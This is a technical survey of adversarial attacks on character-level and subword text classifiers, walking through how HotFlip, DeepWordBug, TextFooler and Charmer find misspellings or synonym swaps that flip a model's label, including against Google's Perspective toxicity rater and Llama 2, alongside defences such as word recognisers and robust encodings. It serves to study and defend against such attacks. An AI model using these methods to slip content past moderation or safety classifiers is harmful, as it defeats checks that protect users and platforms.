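Zhang and colleagues concluded that traditional methods such as n-grams remain strong up to several hundred thousand training texts, and that character-level networks start to do better only at several million. Their results broadly fit this, but dataset size can't be the whole explanation. Their two Yelp datasets are almost equally large, at 560,000 and 650,000 reviews, yet n-grams did better on the first, which has two classes, and character-level networks did clearly better on the second, which has five. Zhang and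 colleagues also did not train on smaller and larger parts of the same dataset, so they couldn't separate the effect of size from that of other differences. For example, they suspected that the networks do better on unpolished text, and their largest datasets are the Amazon reviews.

Later classifiers have surpassed these results. The BERT classifier that Singh and colleagues attacked in 2026 had an error of under 5% on AG's News, and another character-level network had already improved on the 2015 design by 2017. *Do Convolutional Networks need to be Deep for Text Classification?* (Le, Cerisara and Denis, 2017) compared shallow and deep networks on five of the 2015 datasets. Its shallow character-level network applies 700 filters of each of three widths (15, 20 and 25 characters) in parallel, with no further convolutional layers, and keeps only each filter's largest output over the whole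 text. It labelled 90.7% of the AG's News texts correctly, compared with 87.2% for the 2015 network, but only half a point more than the version of the 2015 network that distinguished capitals.

Le and colleagues reached 92.1% with a much deeper character-level network. Depth did not help when the input was words. The shallow word-level network scored 92.2%, and every deeper one scored less. One likely reason is that a character-level network has to build words from letters before it can use them, whereas a word-level network receives whole words as input.

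### The networks in robustness studies

Conneau, Schwenk and colleagues (2016), in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Text Classification*, extended the 2015 design to as many as 49 convolutional layers. All their filters have width 3. Four such layers together cover nine characters, and the network can learn how to combine the short pieces. Each character enters as a list of 16 learned numbers, called an embedding, instead of a one-hot vector. After the last convolution, the network keeps the eight largest values of each of its 512 features, wherever they occur in the text, and passes these 4,096 numbers to the fully connected layers. This makes the network much smaller than the large 2015 one despite its depth, with about 17 million weights at 29 layers.

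Conneau and colleagues got their best error rates on AG's News (8.67%) and Amazon polarity (4.28%) with 29 layers. Increasing the depth to 49 layers made the network harder to train, and its error on the five-class Yelp reviews rose from 35.28% to 37.41%. Ebrahimi and colleagues used this work as their baseline for accuracy. Their own classifier's error of 8.27% was slightly lower, but still higher than that of n-grams with TF-IDF weights.

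That classifier is a CharCNN-LSTM, a design from Kim, Jernite and colleagues (2015), in *Character-Aware Neural Language Models*. It was originally a language model that predicts the next word. It processes a text in four steps:

1. The text is split at the spaces, and filters pass over the characters of each word separately, including markers for the start and end of the word.
2. Max-pooling keeps each filter's largest output within the word, so a word of any length becomes a list with one number per filter.
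3. A highway layer mixes these numbers. For each one it computes a gate *t* between 0 and 1, and outputs *t* times a newly computed value plus (1 − *t*) times the old one.
4. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) goes through the words in order and updates a running summary of the text after each.

The highway layer matters because convolution alone captures mainly spelling. Kim and colleagues found that the words closest to "you" were "your", "young", "four" and "youth" before this layer, and that "we" was the closest after it. Contrary to their expectation, individual filters generally did not pick out meaningful parts of words, such as stems or endings.

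Ebrahimi and colleagues turned the language model into a classifier by adding a layer that computes the class scores from the LSTM's final summary. Their version has 1,000 filters of width 6 and two LSTM layers of 500 units each. It depends on spaces more than the 2015 network does, because a typing error that adds or removes a space changes how the text is divided into words. An error within a word changes the numbers that represent that word and then every later update of the summary.

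Studies that prove robustness use a far simpler network. For SST, Huang and colleagues gave each character an embedding of 150 numbers and used a single convolutional layer with 100 filters of width 5. After the ReLU, the network averages each filter's output over the whole text, and one linear layer turns the 100 averages into two scores. For AG's News, they used filters of width 10 and added two fully connected layers of 100 units. In 2025, Abad Rocamora and colleagues kept the single convolutional layer, the 100 filters and the two widths, but summed the outputs instead of averaging them. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks*, a 2026 work on limiting how much an input change affects a network's output, describes this classifier in its discussion of provable robustness in language models.

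### Why these networks are convenient to analyse

A character-level network represents each character as a one-hot vector, so replacing one letter moves a single 1 in one vector and leaves the rest of the input unchanged. Other models read subword tokens, which come from a tokenizer, a program that splits the text before the model processes it. One wrong letter can replace a single token with three different ones, which changes the length of the input and shifts everything after it. The tokenizer also follows fixed rules instead of computing with adjustable numbers, so the mathematics used on the rest of the network does not apply to it. Abad Rocamora and colleagues name the tokenizer as one of the obstacles to extending their proofs to current models.

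Because the network has no tokenizer, gradients reach every character. A gradient is the rate at which the network's error would change if one of its input numbers changed slightly. A single backward pass gives a gradient for all 70 numbers at every position, including those for characters that are not in the text. For the Soweto item, that makes 98 × 70 = 6,860 estimates of how a different character would affect the error. They are only estimates because a real replacement changes an input from 0 to 1, not by a tiny amount, but they take little computation compared with running the network on every altered text.

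The effect of an edit is also local, at least at first. A filter of width 5 covers 94 windows in a text of 98 characters. Changing the "n" in "township" affects only the five windows that contained " town", "towns", "ownsh", "wnshi" and "nship". The other 89 give the same output. A single replacement affects at most five windows, however long the text is.

Inserting a character breaks up at most four windows, creates at most five new ones, and shifts the rest by one place. If the network adds up the outputs over the whole text, as in the classifier of Abad Rocamora and colleagues, the shift does not affect the total. It does affect the output of the 2015 network, because the shifted characters fall into different pooling groups and their features are multiplied by different weights in the fully connected layer.

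The individual operations are also simple. Convolution is a weighted sum, and increasing an input to ReLU or max-pooling never decreases the output. A proof can therefore use the upper and lower limits on one layer's values to calculate the limits for the next. BERT and large language models are transformers, in which each position can draw on all the others, so an edit can affect the whole text from the first layer on. Abad Rocamora and colleagues point out that the standard transformer has no fixed limit on how much its output can change when its input changes. Dropping the tokenizer would not solve the problem either, because transformers have done poorly on tasks that require reading single characters.

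The networks in the proofs are tiny by comparison. The SST network of Huang and colleagues has 5 × 150 × 100 = 75,000 filter weights and few others, about a thousandth as many as the large 2015 network. The smallest version of Llama 2 has seven billion weights. On AG's News, the small size reduces accuracy surprisingly little. With ordinary training, the network of Huang and colleagues scored 89.5% with fewer than 200,000 weights, while the standard 2015 network scored 87.18% with 96 million. On SST, their character-level network scored 79.8%, five points lower than a word-level network with the same single layer and ready-made word embeddings.

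Huang and colleagues kept their networks shallow to make the proofs easier. More layers could have raised clean accuracy, but the bounds that a proof can establish loosen with each layer, so verified accuracy would have fallen.

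## How attacks search for an edit that changes the answer

A news text of average length has tens of thousands of versions that differ from it by one character. An attack needs to find the harmful ones without running the model on all of them. HotFlip, which Ebrahimi and colleagues published in 2017, uses the gradients of a character-level network for this. Later attacks don't need gradients, so they also work on models whose weights the attacker can't see.

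### HotFlip's estimate

HotFlip looks for edits that raise the network's loss, the measure of error that training is meant to lower. For a classifier, the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. The network in the HotFlip study gave the Soweto item a 57% probability of belonging to World, the correct class, for a loss of 0.56. After HotFlip changed "mood" to "mooP", the network gave a 95% probability to science and technology. That left at most 5% for World, so the loss rose to at least 3.0.

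Replacing character *a* with character *b* lowers the number for *a* in a one-hot vector by 1 and raises the number for *b* by 1. Write *G*(*a*) and *G*(*b*) for the gradients of the loss with respect to those two numbers. To a first approximation, the loss changes by each gradient times the change in its number:

change in loss ≈ *G*(*b*) × (+1) + *G*(*a*) × (−1) = *G*(*b*) − *G*(*a*)

Suppose that at the last letter of "mood" the gradient of the loss is 0.2 for "d", 0.9 for "k" and 1.4 for "P". Changing "d" to "k" should raise the loss by about 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, and changing it to "P" should raise it by about 1.4 − 0.2 = 1.2. After one forward and one backward pass, HotFlip computes this difference for every character at every position and picks the edit with the largest one.

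HotFlip treats an insertion or deletion as a series of replacements. Deleting the "o" from "actor" takes two replacements, because the "r" replaces the "o" and a blank replaces the "r". Longer series would tend to get larger estimates just because they change more numbers, so HotFlip divides each estimate by the square root of twice the number of replacements.

### Searching for several edits

One edit is often not enough to change the answer. A greedy search makes the best edit, recomputes the gradients and repeats, but the best single edit may not be part of the best pair. HotFlip therefore uses beam search, which keeps several partial solutions at each step (ten in the AG's News experiments). It scores a series of edits by adding up the estimates for each one, computed on the text just before that edit.

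Beam search with a beam of width *b* and a limit of *r* edits takes about *br* forward passes and as many backward passes. Running the network on every possible replacement would multiply the number of forward passes by the length of the text and the size of the alphabet. The Soweto item has 98 characters. With an alphabet of 70, a beam width of 10 and a limit of nine edits, beam search needs about 90 passes in each direction, while trying every replacement would take over 600,000 forward passes.

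Gil, Chai and colleagues (2019), in *White-to-Black*, measured how much a wider beam helps HotFlip, using toxic comments from Wikipedia discussions. HotFlip needed an average of 13.8 replacements per comment with a beam width of 1, 4.6 with a width of 5 and 4.5 with a width of 10. Nearly all of the gain came from the roughly 15% of comments that mostly consist of repeated swear words. On the others, HotFlip needed only 2.2 replacements even with a width of 1. Gil and colleagues also tried a variant that uses gradients only to shortlist edits, then runs the network on each of them. It needed 3.2 replacements, so relying on gradient estimates alone sometimes leads to the wrong edit, but each attack took nearly three times as long as HotFlip with a width of 10.

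### Characters on AG's News and words on SST

Ebrahimi and colleagues tested HotFlip on their CharCNN-LSTM for AG's News in two experiments with different rules. The first used a tenth of the test set and allowed replacements, insertions and deletions in up to 10% of a text's characters. An edit could not turn a word into another word in the vocabulary, since that might change the meaning. HotFlip changed an average of 4.18% of the characters to make the model give a wrong answer with at least 50% confidence. That is about ten characters in a text of 240, so the Soweto item, with its single changed letter, makes the attack look stronger than it was on average. When the wrong answer needed 90% confidence, HotFlip still succeeded on more than 90% of the texts.

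The second experiment used the full test set, allowed only replacements and counted any wrong answer as a success. The attack success rate was 98.16%. If that rate covers only texts that the network labelled correctly before the attack, adversarial accuracy was below 2%.

The researchers then used adversarial training, which means training the network on attacked texts as well as ordinary ones. This cut the attack's success rate to 69.32% and lowered the clean error from 8.27% to 7.65%. Training on texts from a cruder attack that tries random characters hardly helped, with a success rate of 95.63%, and adding noise to the numbers that represent each character brought it to 87.43%. Even the best of these networks has an adversarial accuracy of only about 28%, and the full check by Huang and colleagues on SST suggests that HotFlip misses some edits that would change the answer. Part of the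 problem is that beam search is too slow to run on every training text. During training, HotFlip instead replaced 20% of the characters at once after a single backward pass, so the network was trained against a weaker attack than the one used to test it.

People had little trouble with the edits. Crowd workers sorted 600 news texts, half of them altered with edits that had made the network misclassify every one. The workers' median accuracy was 85.71% on the altered texts and 87.49% on the unaltered ones. The two halves contained different texts, so some of the 1.78-point difference may be unrelated to the edits.

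HotFlip can also replace whole words, using one gradient for each word in the vocabulary. Ebrahimi and colleagues tried this on a word-level convolutional network for SST. Because changing "good" to "bad" should change the answer, they allowed a replacement only if the two words' vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.8 (1 means that they point in the same direction). The words also had to be the same part of speech and could not be forms of the same word, and the attack could not replace common function words. With one or two replacements, it changed the network's answer in only 41 sentences, 2% of the test sentences that the network had labelled correctly. In one, a negative review, it replaced "good" with "terrific".

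HotFlip's success rates of 98% for characters and 2% for words are weak evidence that word-level networks are far safer, because the two tests used different models, datasets and rules. In the average news text, HotFlip could change 24 characters to almost anything, while in a film-review sentence it could change two words, and only to close synonyms. We can't tell from these figures how much each difference contributes. An attack with looser rules soon succeeded against the same kind of word-level network on much the same sentences.

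### Attacks that see only the model's outputs

HotFlip is a white-box attack, meaning it needs the model's weights to compute gradients. A black-box attack only sends texts to the model and reads its output, usually a score for each class. Black-box attacks are the only option against an online service such as Google's Perspective, which rates how toxic a comment is.

*Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2018) introduced DeepWordBug, an attack that first finds the words that matter most and then misspells them. One way to measure a word's importance is to replace it with a marker for an unknown word and see how far the model's score falls. If a model gives "This is definitely my favorite restaurant" a 95% probability of being positive, and 70% with "favorite" hidden, the importance of "favorite" is 25 percentage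 points. Another way is to compare the model's score for the text from that word onward with its score for only the text after it.

DeepWordBug chooses the misspelling at random. It swaps two neighbouring letters, or replaces, deletes or inserts one, so "Team" might become "Taem", "Texm", "Tem" or "Tezam". The choice hardly matters against a word-level model, because almost any misspelling produces a word outside the model's dictionary, and the model treats all such words alike.

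With up to 30 edits and the best of four ways of ranking positions to edit, DeepWordBug reduced accuracy on AG's News from 90.0% to 30.8% for the 2015 character-level network and from 90.5% to 21.3% for a word-level LSTM. Against the character-level network, where the attack ranks and replaces single characters, the other three ranking methods left accuracy between 58.6% and 74.1%. Editing random positions left accuracy at 82.4% for the character-level network and 89.3% for the LSTM.

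Each edit to the LSTM's input misspells a different word, so the edit budget lets the attack misspell nearly three quarters of the roughly 41 words in an average AG's News text. Random misspellings on this scale barely reduce the LSTM's accuracy, so the attack's success comes mostly from the ranking.

### TextFooler

TextFooler, from Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, replaces words with synonyms instead of misspelling them. It measures a word's importance by deleting the word and adds a bonus if the deletion changes the label. It then goes through the words from the most to the least important, leaving out function words, and does the following for each:

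1. It collects up to 50 words whose vectors have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the original word.
2. It removes those that are a different part of speech.
3. It puts each remaining word into the text and discards it if a separate network, the Universal Sentence Encoder, finds the new text too different in meaning from the old one.
4. If any of the surviving versions changes the label, it returns the one closest in meaning to the original. Otherwise it keeps the version that lowers the correct label's score most and moves on to the next word.

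There is no limit on the number of words that TextFooler can replace. Jin and colleagues tried it on 1,000 randomly chosen test texts from each dataset. These were the results for BERT in 2019:

| | AG's News | MNLI, matched | MNLI, mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 94.2% | 85.1% | 82.1% |
| Adversarial accuracy | 12.5% | 9.6% | 8.3% |
| Words replaced | 22.0% | 15.2% | 14.6% |
| Queries per text | 357 | 78 | 86 |

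For AG's News, 22% means nine or ten words out of 43. When Jin and colleagues replaced the same share of words but chose them at random, BERT's accuracy on the news texts fell only to 80.8%, so here, too, the ranking of words matters more than the replacements.

TextFooler also reduced a word-level convolutional network's accuracy from 78.0% to 2.8% on Pang and Lee's film-review excerpts, the source of SST's sentences. That is a success rate of 96%, whereas HotFlip found only 41 examples on a network of the same design. TextFooler replaced about three words per excerpt, accepted looser synonyms and could exchange one form of a word for another, as in "face" for "faces". HotFlip's 2% success rate therefore mainly reflects its strict rules. These results don't show whether TextFooler's rules are strict enough to preserve the label, and Jin and colleagues had people check only film reviews and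 photo captions, not AG's News or MNLI.

### Charmer

In the years after TextFooler, many researchers thought spelling correctors had largely solved the problem of character edits. Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*, disputed this with Charmer, a black-box attack that chooses characters far more carefully than DeepWordBug does. It first adds an empty slot before, between and after the characters, which turns "Hello" into "_H_e_l_l_o_", with 11 positions. Filling a slot is an insertion, emptying a letter's position is a deletion, and putting a new character over a letter is a replacement. One procedure can then handle all three:

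1. Put a space at each position in turn, run the model, and record how close it comes to a wrong answer.
2. Keep the 20 positions where this has the greatest effect.
3. Try every character at those positions, run the model on each version, and keep the worst one for the model.
4. Stop if the label is now wrong. Otherwise start again with the edited text until the budget runs out.

Closeness is the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the correct class. With a 70-character alphabet, each edit to a 240-character text takes about 1,900 runs of the model, compared with about 34,000 for trying every character at every position.

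Abad Rocamora and colleagues compared Charmer with older attacks on the same BERT models. Charmer could make up to 20 edits on AG's News and up to 10 on the other datasets. On MNLI, the attacks could edit only the hypothesis. In the table, the number after each success rate is the average Levenshtein distance between the original and the altered text.

| Attack | AG's News | MNLI, matched | SST-2 |
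|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | 60.5% (11.8) | 84.9% (2.3) | 81.4% (3.7) |
| TextFooler | 79.0% (53.2) | 92.3% (9.8) | 95.2% (17.2) |
| Charmer | 98.5% (3.7) | 100% (1.1) | 100% (1.5) |

Measuring distance in character edits puts TextFooler at a disadvantage, because replacing one word counts as several edits. DeepWordBug is the fairer comparison, and Charmer beat it on all three datasets with fewer edits. Charmer was nearly as successful against RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT with improved training. A faster version of Charmer that tries only one position per step succeeded on 95.5% of SST-2 sentences against the smallest chat version of Llama 2 (2023).

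Charmer, a character-level attack, succeeded against BERT on SST-2 64% of the time with a single edit. Adversarial training with Charmer reduced this to 20% and lowered clean accuracy by about five points, but TextFooler, a word-level attack, still succeeded 95% of the time. Training on word-level attacks reduced TextFooler's success rate to 71%, but it lowered clean accuracy by more than 11 points and gave no protection against character edits.

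### Attacks from 2025 and 2026

Much of the recent work on these datasets tries to break the same older models with fewer queries or fewer changes. *RL-ATTACK* compares its attack on MNLI with BERT-Attack, which uses BERT to suggest replacement words. BERT-Attack reduced a BERT classifier's accuracy on the matched pairs to 7.9% with 19 queries per pair, and the new attack reduced it seven points further with four fewer queries. However, the new attack learns by trial and error, so it also has to query a model during training, and the reported count probably doesn't include those queries.

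A newer attack can lower accuracy less than an older one. Singh and colleagues compared their evolutionary attack with two earlier ones, BAE and A2T, on AG's News. BERT's accuracy fell to 82.86% under A2T with 27 queries per text, to 81.55% under BAE with 123, and to 73.17% under the new attack with 218. Seven years earlier, TextFooler had lowered a BERT model's accuracy to 12.5% on the same dataset, though it replaced 22% of the words, compared with 12% for the evolutionary attack. Replacing only a few words can also change a text's meaning. In a text about space tours, A2T changed the day of a Senate vote from Wednesday to Thursday, which keeps the topic but makes the report false.

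Other attacks work out the edits on a model that the attacker owns, without sending trial queries to the target, and rely on the same edits fooling the target too. Gil and colleagues did this in 2019 by training a network to imitate HotFlip, and 42% of the 136 toxic comments they altered lost their toxic label on Perspective. *SEP-Attack* (2026) develops the approach further, and its success rate against BERT on AG's News was 18.3% higher than that of the next-best method. The size of the improvement can depend heavily on the dataset. Against a BERT model trained on HotFlip's output, it was only 3.3% on AG's News but 40.2% on the much longer IMDB reviews.

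*SALMAN* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2025) argues that large language models can often cope with simple word edits, so researchers have to design altered instructions to test them properly. But Charmer's success against Llama 2 shows that some large models were still vulnerable to changes of one or two characters.

### Why success rates from different papers rarely compare

The same attack can score differently in two papers. The accuracies that Jin and colleagues reported for BERT give TextFooler a success rate of 87% on AG's News and 89% on matched MNLI pairs. Abad Rocamora and colleagues found rates of 79% and 92%. With 1,000 texts in each test, the gap on AG's News is too large to be due to chance. The two papers used separately trained BERT models, which may explain some of it.

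Between different attacks, the rules vary far more:

| Attack | What it needs | What it can change | Limit in an AG's News text |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | Gradients | Characters, if the result is not a known word | 10% of characters |
| DeepWordBug | Class scores | Important words, by misspelling them, or single characters | 30 edits |
| TextFooler | Class scores | Words, to synonyms of the same part of speech | Similarity of meaning only |
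| Charmer | Class scores | Any character, including spaces | 20 edits |

An attack's success can depend heavily on which character edits the rules allow. Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested a defence for SST-2 that maps similarly spelled words to the same code before BERT reads them. Earlier tests of such defences had limited attacks to lower-case English letters and one edit per word, and had barred changes to a word's first or last letter and any edits to words of fewer than four letters. Under all these rules, the Charmer attack's success rate was 0.96%. Allowing other characters, such as spaces and punctuation marks, while keeping the remaining rules raised it to 98.09%. Allowing only changes to the first letter instead raised it to 88.93%, while allowing only edits to short words made no difference.

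The number of queries matters when the target is a paid service or blocks suspicious users. A2T's 27 queries per news text might go unnoticed. Charmer needs several thousand, by the estimate above, although a researcher with a copy of the model can run them in under ten seconds. Some services return only a label, without scores, which gives an attack much less information. *LBA* (2026) proposes an attack for that case, designed to use few queries.

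Percentages of changed words also need careful comparison. *RL-ATTACK* reports changing 3.2% of the words in matched MNLI pairs, compared with 15.2% for TextFooler. But Jin and colleagues calculated TextFooler's percentage from the hypothesis alone, which averages 11 words. Since 3.2% of 11 words is only a third of a word, the *RL-ATTACK* figure presumably refers to the whole pair, which has about 33 words. It would then mean about one changed word, compared with between one and two for TextFooler.

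Test samples differ too. Ebrahimi and colleagues used 760 AG's News texts in one experiment and all 7,600 in another, Jin and colleagues drew 1,000 at random, and Abad Rocamora and colleagues took the first 1,000. Some texts are easier to attack than others. Cheng and colleagues rank texts by how much a model distorts the distances between them and their neighbours from its first layer to its last, and report that attacks on the most distorted texts succeed more often. A sample with many such texts would make a model look weaker.

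An attack's success rate is hard to interpret without the model's clean accuracy. An attack would have a 0% success rate against a classifier that gives every text the same label, because no edit could change its answer. *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* (2025) attributes "remarkable robustness" to a RoBERTa model because BERT-Attack had a success rate of 0% against it, but the model's clean accuracy was 35%. In the tests by Abad Rocamora and colleagues, BERT-Attack succeeded against RoBERTa between 28% and 98% of the time, depending on the dataset, so the 0% more likely reflects a fault in the model or the test.

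## Whether reading characters protects a model against typing errors

When Zhang and colleagues introduced their character-level network in 2015, they hoped it would cope with misspellings. A network that works only on characters has no fixed list of words, so unusual combinations of letters "may be naturally learnt". Two years later, Ebrahimi and colleagues concluded from their experiments with HotFlip that character-level models are "highly sensitive" to small edits. Both could be right, because Zhang and colleagues meant ordinary misspellings, while HotFlip searches for the most harmful edits.

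### What the model receives when a letter is wrong

If someone types "loral" instead of "local", a word-level model loses the word, because it replaces every word outside its vocabulary with the same "unknown" symbol. This happens whichever letter is wrong, but the rest of the sentence stays intact.

A character-level model computes a vector for any string of letters, so it needs no symbol for unknown words, but the vector for a misspelling may be close to that of a different word. Ebrahimi and colleagues looked for such cases in their CharCNN-LSTM by comparing the vectors from its highway layer. The closest words to "loral" were "moral", "Moral", "coral" and "morals". "Taln", a misspelling of "talk", was closest to "tall" and "tale", and "pas!t" was closest to "pasturing". Other errors did less damage. The closest words to "actr" were "act", "acting", "actress" and "acts", which have to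 do with actors. The researchers chose examples in which the original word was not among the five nearest, so the examples don't show how often this happens.

A subword model splits a misspelling into pieces it knows. If "terrible" is a single token, "terible" might become "ter" and "ible", and the model has to recognise the word from pieces it has rarely seen together. Xue, Barua and colleagues (2021) point out in *ByT5* that a typo can completely change a word's tokens. Very common misspellings may be an exception. According to Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) in *TokSuite*, a tokenizer built from web pages with many instances of "teh" is more likely to have a token for it.

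### Chosen typos in film reviews

Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, compared classifiers that take words, characters or subwords as input on the two-class version of SST. Three of their classifiers were LSTMs that read each sentence in both directions. One took whole words, one characters, and one both. The fourth was BERT, which uses subword tokens.

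The attack could swap two neighbouring letters, delete a letter, insert one, or replace one with a letter from a neighbouring key. It could not change the first or last letter of a word, function words, or words of fewer than four letters. With one edit, the attack tried every allowed version, so the measured robust accuracy is exact. With two, it kept the most promising first edit and then tried every possible second edit, which gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy.

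| Input | Clean accuracy | One edit | Two edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 79.2% | 58.6% | 40.2% |
| Characters | 70.3% | 32.6% | 14.0% |
| Words and characters | 80.5% | 56.6% | 35.6% |
| Subword tokens (BERT) | 90.3% | 45.8% | 24.6% |

The word-level model was the most robust. A single edit could make it mislabel 26% of the sentences it had labelled correctly, compared with 49% for BERT and 54% for the character-level model. A classifier that always answers "positive" would be about 50% accurate under any attack, which is higher than BERT's accuracy after a single edit.

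Pruthi and colleagues explain the difference by the number of distinct inputs an attacker can create. Almost every edit to "beautiful" gives a word-level model the same "unknown" symbol, but a character-level or subword model receives a different input each time, and one of these may cause a wrong answer. The results for swaps and insertions fit this explanation. A word allows only a few swaps but many insertions, because any letter can go in any gap. Accuracy was 64.3% under swaps and 60.0% under insertions for the word-level model, compared with 53.6% and 33.8% for the character-level model and 64.1% and 46.2% for BERT.

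The character-level model was weak even without an attack, perhaps because 6,920 training sentences are too few to learn English spelling from. It was also an LSTM, not a convolutional network, but convolutional networks trained on SST look similarly fragile. In the 2025 study by Abad Rocamora and colleagues, the accuracy of one type trained specifically to limit the effect of edits still fell from 63.95% to 39.68% after one chosen edit and to 19.92% after two.

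### Recognising or merging words before classification

Pruthi and colleagues then placed a second model, a word recogniser, in front of the classifier to predict the correct form of each word. The recogniser reads the whole sentence and represents each word by its first letter, its last letter and an unordered count of the letters in between. Swapping two of those inner letters doesn't change the representation, and BERT with such a recogniser scored 88.3% both with and without swaps.

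The recogniser knows only 10,000 words, so the researchers tried three ways of handling the others. With all four types of edit allowed, these were BERT's results:

| Defence | Words recognised wrongly | Accuracy after one edit | After two edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 45.8% | 24.6% |
| Pass unknown words on unchanged | 10.2% | 68.0% | 58.5% |
| Ask a second recogniser that knows 78,000 words | 6.9% | 73.0% | 67.5% |
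| Replace unknown words with "a" | 10.6% | 75.0% | 68.0% |

Replacing unknown words with "a" worked best, although it got more words wrong than the second recogniser did. Its advantage is that it gives an attacker fewer options, which Pruthi and colleagues measured as sensitivity, the number of distinct inputs that reach the classifier divided by the number of edits tried. With the recogniser in front of a character-level or subword classifier, inserting letters into a word gave a sensitivity of 19.2% if unknown words passed through unchanged and 0.8% if "a" replaced them. The two best versions differ little in accuracy, so the comparison with passing unknown words through unchanged is more convincing.

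Training BERT on misspelled reviews helped far less. Accuracy after one edit was 47.0% with adversarial training. With training on randomly misspelled copies it was 41.0%, which is lower than with no defence. The trained models didn't generalize to misspellings of other words.

*Robust Encodings* (Jones, Jia and colleagues, 2020) allows far more edits, since every word in a sentence can contain a typo at the same time, again with its first and last letters fixed. "The movie was miserable" then has 431,842,320 possible versions, and SST-2 sentences have about 10⁹⁷ on average. A spelling corrector can't always recover the original, because some typos could come from more than one word. "Aut", for example, could be "at" with an extra letter or "aunt" with one missing.

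Their defence avoids having to choose by giving such words the same code. It works as follows:

1. Take the 100,000 most frequent words and link any two that share a possible typo.
2. Divide the linked words into groups.
3. Replace each word with the most frequent word in its group.
4. Replace each typo with the code for the most frequent word that it could come from, and any other unknown string with a blank.

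BERT then learns the task from the rewritten texts. Putting all linked words in one group would give almost complete protection, but would also merge words that BERT has to distinguish. For example, "at" and "about" share no typos, but a chain of links through rarer words such as "abet" connects them. The better version of the defence therefore separates some linked words, especially frequent ones, although a few typos will then change the code.

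For 66% of SST-2 sentences, every allowed version of the sentence leads to the same rewritten text. Most of the others lead to only a handful, so a computer can check them all. This gives an exact robust accuracy, even though the number of allowed versions is enormous. For the other two systems in the table, Jones and colleagues could report only adversarial accuracy from a limited search.

| System | SST-2, clean | SST-2, with typos | MNLI, clean | MNLI, with typos |
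|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 93.8% | 8.7% | 84.6% | 0.7% |
| BERT with a word recogniser | 89.6% | 53.2% | 75.9% | 23.0% |
| BERT with robust encodings | 83.1% | 80.7% | 69.1% | 62.8% |

The encoding lowers accuracy on clean text by about 11 points on SST-2 and 15 on MNLI. The loss is probably larger on MNLI because its labels often depend on small differences between two sentences, which the encoding can erase.

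Both defences give the classifier less information about individual characters, which is the opposite of what Zhang and colleagues proposed. They also depend on which letters an attack is allowed to change. Robust encodings, for example, almost entirely stopped Charmer on SST-2 until Abad Rocamora and colleagues let the attack change first letters too.

### Typing errors that nobody chose

In the DeepWordBug experiments on AG's News, edits at random positions hurt the 2015 character-level network more than the word-level LSTM. This gives little support to the idea that character-level models could do badly under attack but still handle ordinary typing errors well. Such a difference could arise because an attacker benefits from having many distinct inputs to choose from, whereas a careless typist doesn't search through them.

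In *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, Belinkov and Bisk (2017) tested errors of this kind on three systems that translate into English. Two of them read characters. One, charCNN, applies convolutional filters to the letters of each word, much like the CharCNN-LSTM that HotFlip attacked. The other, char2char, reads the whole sentence as characters and writes its translation character by character. The third system, Nematus, uses subword tokens.

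The researchers added artificial errors to transcripts of TED talks, usually one per word. They also collected real misspellings from Wikipedia edits and language learners' essays, and substituted them for the correct words in the transcripts wherever they had a match. These substitutions changed about 40% of the German words. The table gives the German results in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 based on how many word sequences a translation shares with a human one.

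| German text | charCNN | char2char | Nematus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 34.79 | 29.97 | 34.22 |
| Two letters swapped in each word | 9.25 | 5.68 | 3.39 |
| One wrong key in each word | 6.40 | 2.96 | 0.61 |
| Real misspellings | 14.02 | 12.68 | 10.68 |

The character-based systems did somewhat better than the subword system, but none produced useful translations. In Czech, however, the subword system scored highest on real misspellings, with 11.88, compared with 11.42 and 10.20 for the character-based systems. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the input unit, because the three systems have different designs. Belinkov and Bisk also trained charCNN themselves, on TED talks, but used ready-made versions of the other two.

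Training on errors had a much larger effect than the choice of input. After training on German text with one wrong key per word, charCNN scored 33.28 on such text, nearly matching the original system's score on correct text, but its score on real misspellings stayed at about 14. After training on real misspellings, it scored 34.59 on those and 4.80 on wrong keys. A version trained on a mixture of shuffled letters, wrong keys and real misspellings scored between 29 and 32 on every type of German text, including unaltered text.

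A character-level network can learn to handle misspellings, as Zhang and colleagues hoped, but mainly the types it saw in training. The result for real misspellings may be too optimistic because Belinkov and Bisk drew the training and test errors from the same list, so some of the improvement could come from memorising particular misspellings.

The network's filters help explain how it learns this. Each filter covers six letters, and its weights normally differ by position. After training on shuffled words, the weights at the six positions became almost equal, so the filters recorded which letters were present and largely ignored their order. Belinkov and Bisk also built a system that always averages the letters of a word. It scored 27.53 on German whether or not the letters were shuffled, which was about seven points below charCNN's score on correct text. With one wrong key per word, it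 scored only 3.34.

One study found that training on artificial errors alone never led to good translations of real misspellings. However, *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019) found that a transformer with a convolutional character encoder was significantly more robust to frequent real misspellings after training on artificial errors. Artificial errors can therefore help, though how much may depend on the kinds of error and on the model.

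Real misspellings lowered Google Translate's score on German from 38.7 to 18.6, and correcting the text first with Google's spell checker raised it only to 25.0. In Czech, the checker lowered the score from 12.3 to 11.2, probably because it often had to choose among many grammatical forms of the same word.

### Language models that read bytes

Later models replaced characters with bytes, the units in which computers store text. An unaccented English letter takes one byte, and many other characters take two or more. Since a byte has only 256 possible values, these models can read any text without an "unknown" symbol.

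Xue and colleagues introduced ByT5, a byte-level version of Google's subword model mT5. They report that byte-level models are "significantly more robust to noise", although ByT5 saw only about a quarter as much text in training as mT5. An mT5 token covers 4.1 bytes on average, so the same number of input units contains much less text for ByT5.

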